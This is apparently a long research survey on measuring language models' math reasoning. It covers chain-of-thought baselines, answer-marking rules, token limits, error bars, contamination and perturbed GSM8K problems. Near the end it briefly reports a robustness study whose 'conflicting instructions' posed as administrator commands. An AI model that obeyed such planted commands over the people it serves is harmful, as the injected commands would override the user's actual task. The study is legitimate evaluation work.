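| Ministral 3 14B | 13.9B | 2.4 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 95.1 | 65.6 | 65.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675B (41B) | 0.3 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 41.4 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 125B (10B) | 0.3 | 40.2 | 51.2 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552B (8–16B) | 9.7 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 97.0 | 25.8 | 27.8 |

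Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored about 56% when asked to answer directly (the requested baseline). The Mistral model wrote almost no working, but the Llama model wrote long replies to two in five problems, and its score fell to 34.5% when it couldn't do so (the forced baseline). A chain of thought therefore adds 20 points more for the Llama model than for the Mistral model over the forced baseline, but slightly less over the requested baseline.

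The forced baseline has its own flaw, as the Qwen3.5 row shows. This model already gave answers without working when asked, yet it scored 11 points higher when the researchers wrote the start of its reply. Starting a reply can evidently change the answer for reasons other than the removal of working.

The flagship was the most accurate of all 36 models on both mathematics tests. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long replies to 79% of the MATH-500 problems. A chain of thought added 2.7 points to its requested baseline and 16.0 to its forced one. The first figure understates how much the model relies on written working, because many of the requested-baseline replies already included it. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the gains were smaller, at 1.4 and 6.1 points. The flagship got 90.2% of that sample right in the forced baseline, so it can now do most school problems with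 almost no written steps.

### How often the choice of baseline changes the order

Ariel's team compared all 406 pairs of the 29 models to see which model in each pair gained more. Switching from one baseline to the other reversed the order of 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500 the order also changed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines. Changing only the prompt template mattered less. Under the same baseline, any two templates ordered 92% to 96% of pairs the same way.

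The requested baseline also depends on how the tester words the request. Rewording it reversed 13% of pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% under the forced baseline. When the prompt didn't mention working, the models gave long replies to almost every GSM8K problem, and the two baselines disagreed on half of all pairs. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of replies were long. Accuracy under the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whatever the wording.

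These figures come from tests in English that used greedy decoding and only one answer format, a final answer in a box. The decoding method probably matters little, since sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changed the average gains of five models by less than a point. The range of models is a more serious limit, because the main set stops at 35B parameters and the six larger models were too few to show a trend with size. The two baselines also disagreed on 9 of the 45 comparisons among those six.

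### Correcting for unrequested working

A tester who knows how often a model gives long replies can estimate one gain from the other. Let w be the share of long replies in the requested baseline, C the accuracy with a chain of thought and F the accuracy in the forced baseline. Suppose that long replies are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The requested accuracy R is then a weighted average:

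R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

The estimated gain is therefore the forced-baseline gain multiplied by 1 − w. For the flagship on MATH-500, w was 0.79 and the forced-baseline gain was 16.0 points, so the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9, which includes the estimate.

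Across the 29 models, the correction removed most of the disagreement on MATH-500, reducing the number of model pairs ranked in a different order from 84 to 24. On GSM8K the number fell only from 83 to 48. The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. On MATH-500, long requested replies were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers to the same problems and 17.7% for forced answers. The working that models produced unprompted was evidently less thorough than their prompted working, or was missing from some of the long replies.

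The correction failed on a fourth test, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of the answers are long names, so a long reply is weak evidence of reasoning, and a chain of thought added less than a point for the median model. For numerical problems, the method is useful and easy to apply, because counting w requires no answer key and a count from 50 problems agreed almost perfectly with one from the full test.

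### Do larger models gain more?

The 2022 claim that larger models gain more holds up differently under the two baselines. These are the numbers of model series, out of the eight that Ariel's team checked, in which the gain rose with size:

| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

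Using the forced baseline weakens the claim on MATH-500 and strengthens it on BIG-Bench Hard, so neither baseline consistently favours large models. The counts are also coarse, because even a slight rise counts as a success and some series have only two sizes. The GSM8K results show no sign of a general rule. In the Mistral family in the table above, the gain over either baseline falls from 70 points for the smallest model to about 40 for the largest, because all three score around 95% with a chain of thought and the largest scores much higher than the smallest without one.

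The older claim that chain-of-thought prompting hurts small models has held up less well. The smallest model lost accuracy in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the test and the baseline.

Ranking models by ability instead of size gives a clearer result. On MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy in the forced baseline went with about one extra point of gain over it. In the requested baseline, there was practically no such relation. Most of the difference came from long replies, which hid much of what the stronger models gained from written working. (On GSM8K the gain rose with ability under one baseline and fell under the other, but neither trend was clearly different from zero.)

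This affects how to read the Wharton conclusion, because that study relied on requested baselines. Its finding that older and smaller models benefit most fairly describes what happens when a user adds a step-by-step request to a prompt, but it does not show that newer models need written working less. The flagship's 16-point difference on MATH-500 suggests that even a very strong model still needs written working for some problems.

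### Why answer-only examples seem to help or hurt

The choice of baseline can even determine whether a prompt raises or lowers accuracy. Ariel's team showed the models five GSM8K questions with their answers but no working, then asked the real question. These examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 in the forced baseline.

This is probably because the models copied the style of the examples. The share of long replies fell from 44% to 4%, so in the requested baseline the models stopped writing out the working that had been helping them. In the forced baseline they were already answering without working, and the examples helped a little. The order of 181 of the 406 pairs (45%) differed between the two ways of measuring, more than twice as many as for chain-of-thought prompting.

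The same effect makes the gains of 2022 hard to compare with later ones. Wei and colleagues got their direct answers by showing models eight examples without working, which would have discouraged the models from writing out their own, much as Ariel's five examples did. A tester who simply asks a current model for the answer does nothing to discourage written working, and so will find a smaller gain from chain-of-thought prompting even if the model depends on that working just as much.

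### Which baseline suits which purpose

Ariel and colleagues conclude that the right baseline depends on the purpose. A company that plans to ask a model for short answers should measure the gain against the exact wording of that request, to learn what a longer and slower answer would add in practice. A researcher who wants to know how well a model calculates without written steps should use the forced baseline and check that beginning the reply has not distorted the answers.

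Choosing models by the wrong baseline can reduce the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The team considered a company that runs many models but can afford chain-of-thought prompting for only a third of them. If the company chose that third by forced-baseline gains but then used the models with an ordinary request, it would gain 13 fewer points per chosen model on MATH-500, and 9 fewer on GSM8K, than if it had chosen by requested-baseline gains. The opposite mistake lost between 2 and 3 points on these tests. For a company that does not yet know how it will use its models, the team recommends splitting a trial evenly between the two baselines.

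The current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off. Unless testers can write the start of the model's reply, they can get a direct answer only by asking for one, and the model may still reason at length before giving it.

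## How large must an accuracy gap be before it means anything?

Two models can get different scores on a test without differing in ability. The marking program may misread one model's answers more often than the other's, or one model may have been lucky with the questions. A one-point gap between two models that score about 95% on GSM8K could easily be luck. A badly chosen marking rule can move a model's score by more than thirty points.

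### From a reply to a mark

A marking program has to find the answer in a model's reply before comparing it with the stored answer. Kojima and colleagues used a rule that took the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" became 375 and was marked correct only if the stored answer was 375. For prompts with worked examples, their program looked for the words "The answer is" and, if they were missing, took the last number in the reply.

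The wording of the request for an answer also affected the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting. When the researchers shortened the request to "The answer is", text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith rose by 5.0 points without a chain of thought but by only 0.6 points with one. The gain therefore shrank by 4.4 points, although the model was the same.

Testers now mostly choose between strict and lenient marking. Strict marking counts a number only if it appears in a required place, such as inside a box or after four hash signs. Lenient marking also counts numbers elsewhere, and the simplest version takes the last number in the reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3 8B answer the GSM8K test once and marked the same replies in three ways. Accuracy was 90.4% under the last-number rule, 87.9% under the hash-sign rule, and 54.6% under a rule that searched for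 certain phrases and equals signs.

Strict marking counts correct answers as wrong if they are in the wrong format. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 122B for direct answers to GSM8K problems, it left out the required box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies and usually wrote just the number. It scored 11.4% under strict marking and 40.2% under lenient marking. Ministral 3 8B, which has a fourteenth of its parameters, beat it under strict marking with 23.7% but scored 16 points below it under lenient marking. Qwen3.5 122B did use the box with a chain of thought, so strict marking would also have inflated its chain-of-thought gain from 57 points to 85.

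The choice of marking rule can reverse which model scores higher. In *vSkipper* (2026), a model modified to skip some of its layers scored 5.5 points below the original model under the lenient last-number rule and 5.3 points above it under the strict rule. The modified model ended its replies with a line such as "Confidence: 95%", so the last-number rule took 95 as the answer. The strict rule failed to extract an answer from a fifth of the original model's replies, for instance when there was a dollar sign before the number.

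A combined rule avoids most of these errors by using the strict rule wherever it finds an answer and taking the last number in the reply otherwise. *zip2zip++* (2026) adopted nearly the same rule, which raised one 14B model's GSM8K score from 49% to 70% and changed no other result by more than half a point. Ariel's team wrote a more elaborate lenient rule and had people check 215 answers that only this rule accepted. The checkers judged 98.1% of those answers correct.

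Strict marking lowers most models' scores only a little. Across the 29 models in Ariel's main tests, it lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 1.8 points for the requested baseline and 4.1 points with a chain of thought. But it can make a comparison misleading if one model loses far more than the rest.

### Does strict marking hurt small models most?

Very small models have more trouble following a requested format. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a 1B Llama model used the requested format in only 1.5% of its replies on a medical coding task, while models above 4B did so in at least 93.9%. A boxed number is a simpler format, so the difference on word problems is probably smaller.

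Above a few billion parameters, training seems to matter more than size, and the 122B Qwen model is the clearest example. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses lenient GSM8K scores because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly under strict marking. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of training a model to solve GSM8K problems. Most of the trained versions scored one or two points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking, but one scored 9.2 points lower, even though its lenient score was as good as the others'.

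### Replies that hit the length limit

Testers set a maximum number of tokens per reply, and a model that reaches it before giving its answer gets no marks. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, with the reasoning mode off:

| Limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.85 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.55 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.04 |
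| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.18 |

A tester who set a 256-token limit would have concluded that this model fails half of all school problems. With reasoning mode on, accuracy at the same limit was 8.4%, because the model used all 256 tokens for reasoning and never started its answer.

Short token limits reduce accuracy most in reasoning models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 72.2% to 53.5%. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens per reply. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 93.3% of Qwen3 4B's replies and lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%.

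Some evidence suggests that small models reach their token limit more often than large ones. Ariel and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems with reasoning modes on and a limit of 30,720 tokens. Qwen3.5 9B hit the limit in 83% of its replies and Qwen3.5 35B in 37%. But the previous generation's models, from 8B to 32B, hit it in at most 1.4%, so the generation mattered far more than the size.

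When a model reaches the token limit before answering, whether it has really failed depends on the limit. A limit of 256 tokens is too low, so the tester is responsible for the failure. But a model that has written 30,000 tokens on a school problem without answering has failed in a way that its users would notice too.

### How far luck can move a score

Even with perfect marking, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error then says how far the score would typically move with another draw. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is:

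standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 95% score on the 1,319 GSM8K problems is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,319) = 0.006, or 0.6 points. For an 80% score on 30 AIME questions, it is 7.3 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, runs from 93.8% to 96.2% for GSM8K and from about 66% to 94% for AIME.

The formula is unreliable near 100%. It gives a model with 30 right answers out of 30 a standard error of zero, even though 30 questions can't establish its accuracy exactly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that includes the Wilson interval, which puts that model's accuracy between 89% and 100%.

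Greedy decoding does not remove the luck in which questions a test includes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The choice of questions therefore matters unless those 100 are the only ones of interest.

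### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A solves 1,253 GSM8K problems (95.0%) and model B solves 1,240 (94.0%). If they had taken different tests, the standard error of the gap would be 0.9 points, the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors.

They took the same test, though, and most of the problems cannot tell them apart. Say that both models solve 1,213 problems and both fail 39. Only the other 67 matter, of which A alone solves 40 and B alone solves 27. With a and b for these two counts, the paired standard error is:

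√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n = √(67 − 0.13) / 1,319 = 0.6 points

The gap is 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.2. Since the interval includes zero, A's lead could be due to chance. If the models were equally good, each of the 67 problems would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 27 would come up about one time in seven.

The same gap can be convincing if the models disagree on fewer problems. If A alone solved 16 problems and B alone solved 3, the gap would still be 1.0 point, but the standard error would be 0.3, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 200 times if the models were equally accurate. A comparison therefore needs the results for each problem, which published score tables leave out.

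Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the scores. In tests of many pairs of models, the paired standard error of a gap was usually about the same as one model's own standard error, as it is in the first example above. A gap between two models of similar strength therefore needs to be about twice that figure:

| Test | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) | Gap needed (points) |
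|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 80 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 80 | 7.3 | 14.3 |

By this rule, several gaps mentioned earlier are too small to mean much. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and GPT-5 Nano by 2.2, and only the second gap is larger than chance would easily produce. Llama 3.3 70B's lead of 2.0 points over the older 405B model could also be chance, so the two models are better described as level. In 2022, PaLM 8B lost 0.8 points on GSM8K when it wrote out its working, which is weak evidence that the working hurt its accuracy. The largest models' gains of 20 to 40 points are too large to attribute to chance.

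One model may be better than another even if the gap between their scores is below the threshold, because the test may be too small to detect the difference. In an example with plausible but invented figures, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time.

Comparing more models makes it more likely that some gap will appear real by chance. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still find a difference in about two pairs. Chandrahas corrected for this in a published table of nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer distinguishable from chance, including a 1.3-point gap between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A paired test might have confirmed some of the three,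 but it requires each model's results on individual questions, which were not public.

### Asking each question more than once

When a model samples its tokens, part of the luck in its score comes from the answers and part from the questions. With K answers to each question, Miller writes the squared standard error as:

(V + W / K) / n

Here V is the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. If the chance of solving a question is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Sampling four answers per question instead of one then halves the squared standard error, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

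Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to save computation. If the questions in this example are true-or-false, the model then gives its more likely answer every time, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls to zero, but V triples to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single sampled answer, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

Repeating each question can greatly reduce the standard error of a gap in practice. Using about 1,000 answers per question on MATH-500, Wang found that variation between questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error as variation between answers to the same question. Enough repeats would therefore cut the total standard error by more than half. But eight runs of 60 AIME questions still test only 60 questions, and treating them as 480 independent results makes a score look more precise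 than it is.

### Seeds, settings and hardware

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores move when the tester changes something other than the model, such as the random seed or top-p. The random seed is the number that starts the random draws of tokens, so a new seed gives new answers. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens from those draws. They tested nine models with 1.5B or 7B parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a 40-question contest.

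| What changed | Reported effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed | standard deviation of 5 to 15 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8 |
| Computer cluster | up to 8 |
| Testing software | 0 for one model, 4.5 for another |

The 15-point figure for seeds is probably the range between the best and worst runs, since it is too large to be a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed 9.1 points, and the paper reports none above 9.0. For example, a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with only 0.3 on MATH-500. Some of the effect of hardware and software is probably also chance, since even an average of ten AIME runs varies by a point or two.

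Several published improvements disappeared in these tests. The developers of three models called Open-RS had started from that 1.5B model and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on contest mathematics. Across ten runs on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three models, no clear improvement on the base model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same base, reached 37.0% and also improved on the other tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

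A model's accuracy can depend on the software that runs it, even when different programs are supposed to do the same calculation. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy differed by 16.6 points across five such programs. Some had unsuitable default settings, and others rounded numbers differently.

Rounding is also why greedy decoding does not always produce the same text twice. When Ariel and colleagues reran 50 long replies from Qwen3.5 122B, only one had identical text, although 41 received the same mark as before. With software designed to prevent this variation, Llama 3.1 70B repeated all 50 of its replies exactly.

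Prompt format also affects accuracy. Hochlehnert's team found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without the chat layout used in their training. In tests by Ariel's team, rewording the request for a direct answer changed average GSM8K accuracy by up to about 11 points.

### What a size comparison should report

Much of this information is missing from published work. According to Verma, Pape's team found that only about 36% of papers that released no code named the software that ran the model. A comparison of model sizes should state:

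- each model's exact version, its total and active parameters, and whether its reasoning mode was on
- the full prompt, including any worked examples, and how the tester obtained direct answers
- the temperature, the software and hardware, and the number of answers per question
- the length limit and the share of each model's replies that reached it
- the marking rule, the share of each model's replies that it could not read, and the scores under both strict and lenient marking
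- the number of questions and the standard error of each score
- the paired gap with its 95% interval, how many problems each model alone solved, and how many pairs of models the tester compared

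## Do the scores hold when the problems are new or altered?

An accuracy gap that is too large to be due to chance can still mislead if one of the models was trained on the test questions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. OpenAI published GSM8K with its solutions in 2021, and developers train their models largely on text from the web, where copies are easy to find.

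A contaminated model may answer the kennel problem with 147 because that number followed the same text in its training data, whether or not it can do the multiplication. Contamination raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Suppose one model can work out 70% of a test's problems and another 95%, and both have also memorized the answers to a random fifth of the test. They will score 76% and 96%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 20.

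Developers often remove training documents that share long runs of words with a well-known test, but this can miss reworded copies. Outsiders can rarely search the training data, so they write new problems of the same kind or alter the old ones and see whether scores fall.

### New problems written to match GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps, then wrote a new one that also took that many.

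A fall in scores could reflect harder problems, so the team spent most of its effort matching the difficulty of the two sets. Other people solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the original. This and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

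People could barely tell the new problems from the GSM8K ones. They were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model that scores around 80%, a difference of up to about three points between the two sets could be luck, so luck does not explain the largest drops. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both sets.

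Either strong models can solve such problems whether or not they were trained on them, or their developers kept the test out of the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data only for its largest model.

Even the affected models could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2, which has 2.7B parameters, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times as large, solved about as many.

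The researchers also measured how readily each model would reproduce GSM8K, using the probability it gave to the text of the test items. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to lose more points on the new problems. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order.

Because the correlation is weak, the drops may also have other causes. One of the models with the largest drops, a 7B Mistral model trained further on mathematics, assigned the test items a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems that resemble the test, or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Either practice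 would raise the score even if the training data contained no test items.

The GSM1k team promised to publish the benchmark's problems by June 2025, so models trained since then may have seen them.

### Old problems with new names and numbers

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones, and a program can do it again for every test. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. One original problem has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, for 62 toys in all, so the answer is 14. Its template has blanks for the names and numbers, and rules that keep the answer sensible. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems, then tested 25 models on them with eight worked examples in the prompt.

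They also made some of the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 31 dollars. An added clause lowers the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs 24 dollars. A second added clause takes 25% off bills above 10 dollars, which lowers the cost to 18 dollars.

Another version added a detail that should not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

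These are the percentages of problems that nine of the models solved:

| Model | Size | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 46.0 | 40.1 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8B | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
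| Phi-3 medium | 14B | 89.0 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | undisclosed | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | undisclosed | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered most models' scores by a few points, and the numbers mattered more than the names. Adding clauses lowered the smaller models' scores far more, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model, handled them easily. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered every model's score sharply. It still misled some models after they were shown eight solved versions of the same question without the detail.

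Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. As evidence, they also cited the variation in scores between the 50 sets of 100 problems, which differed only in names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

### How much of the drop is real?

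*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) explained why the variation between sets is weak evidence. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its best and worst scores across 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points through luck alone, which is more than Gemma 2 9B's scores varied.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a question should solve every version of it, so there should be almost no variation to explain. This is a reasonable standard for reliability, but a model can fall short of it through arithmetic slips as well as faulty reasoning, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

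Models are more likely to make arithmetic slips with larger numbers. The toy template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it cannot produce the original problem, which has 62 toys. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that these larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5 mini's chance of getting all the sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point drop is about three-quarters of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, although one template may not be typical.

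Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the 25 models on the original problems and the versions with new names and numbers. They allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one template are not 50 separate problems, since all versions of a hard template tend to be hard. For each language model they fitted a statistical formula called a mixed model:

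log-odds of a correct answer = template's difficulty + b × version

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. Version is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one. The formula is "mixed" because it combines a separate difficulty for each template with an effect, b, that all templates share. If b is negative, the language model does worse on altered problems than on original problems from the same templates.

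To test whether b could be due to chance, the researchers re-estimated it 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They called a drop significant if fewer than 2.5% of the estimates were on the other side of zero.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. Phi-2 fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, and the other seven lost between 6.9 and 8.5 points. All eight have 9B parameters or fewer. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

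The other drops may still be real. 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the altered problems, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, the test often can't distinguish a loss of that size from luck. The results undermine the claim that every model was clearly affected, but they don't show that most models were unaffected.

Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the altered problems contain larger numbers. For each problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so 10 counts as 1 and 100 as 2. When they included this sum in the formula, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

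Phi-2's drop seems to come largely from arithmetic errors. When the researchers had Phi-2 write a short program for each problem and ran the program on a computer, the model solved 63.0% of the original problems and 66.6% of the altered ones. Larger numbers were not the main cause of the drops for Gemma 2 9B (the version not trained to follow instructions) and Mathstral 7B, a Mistral model for mathematics. Those drops were significant only with the original prompt format, and the researchers could find no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

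The re-test also casts doubt on some published figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma 7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, the largest drop of any model, but Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% and 47.7%. The published 25.6% matches the figure for another version of the same model, so it may be a copying error.

Długosz and colleagues did not re-test the longer problems or those with irrelevant details, so none of this applies to those problems. They also left out OpenAI's models and any models newer than the original list, so their largest model has 27B parameters.

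### When is a detail irrelevant?

*GSM-Symbolic* became best known for showing that adding irrelevant details to problems lowers models' scores. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of that test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 altered problems. The models' scores fell by almost as much as in 2024.

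Many of these details were not clearly irrelevant. In one, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change his total. GPT-5.5 checked all 945 and classified only 117 as irrelevant, such as the number of days off someone had taken in an earlier month. On those 117 problems, scores fell by at most 2 points, which could be due to chance.

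This suggests much of the 2024 drop came from models making reasonable use of ambiguous information. But a language model chose which problems to keep, so it may have selected the details that are easiest for language models to ignore. A second model would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, though the drop on those was also indistinguishable from zero. Some of the original mistakes were plain errors. One problem included today's prices and the fact that they had been 10% lower last year. The task was to find the cost now, but o1-preview calculated last year's cost.

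### Seven kinds of change

Altering problems in several ways can show where weaker models fall behind. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (August 2026) made 4,473 altered items from the 100 original problems that Apple had used. A language model wrote the changes, at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of its attempts.

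Six kinds of change leave the correct answer the same. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so that the right response is to point this out. Golsefid tested the reasoning model o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, with heavily altered items counting for more:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
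|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Unanswerable question | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

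Noise and added text separated the weaker models from the stronger ones more than the other changes did. Misspellings lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 25 points but barely affected the two strongest models. Irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points, and extra background lowered it by 25. Neither hurt Phi-4-mini's score, although it was the weakest model on unaltered problems, so such weaknesses depend on the particular model as well as its general ability.

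Rewording the problems made little difference to any of the four models' scores, but conflicting instructions lowered them all. The mildest of these instructions hinted at using the wrong operation, and the strongest posed as commands from an administrator.

The irrelevant sentences had to pass a check that they didn't change the question, and they hardly affected three of the four models. This supports the idea that ambiguity caused much of the 2024 drop.

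The stronger models had no advantage on unanswerable questions. All four models scored between 92% and 95% at noticing when essential information was missing, but only 36% to 74% when the question asked for something nobody could know yet. When the question rested on something impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini noticed in only 7% to 8% of cases and calculated an answer in the rest. Phi-4-mini noticed in 47%. GPT-4o mini marked all the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so these figures are less certain than the others.

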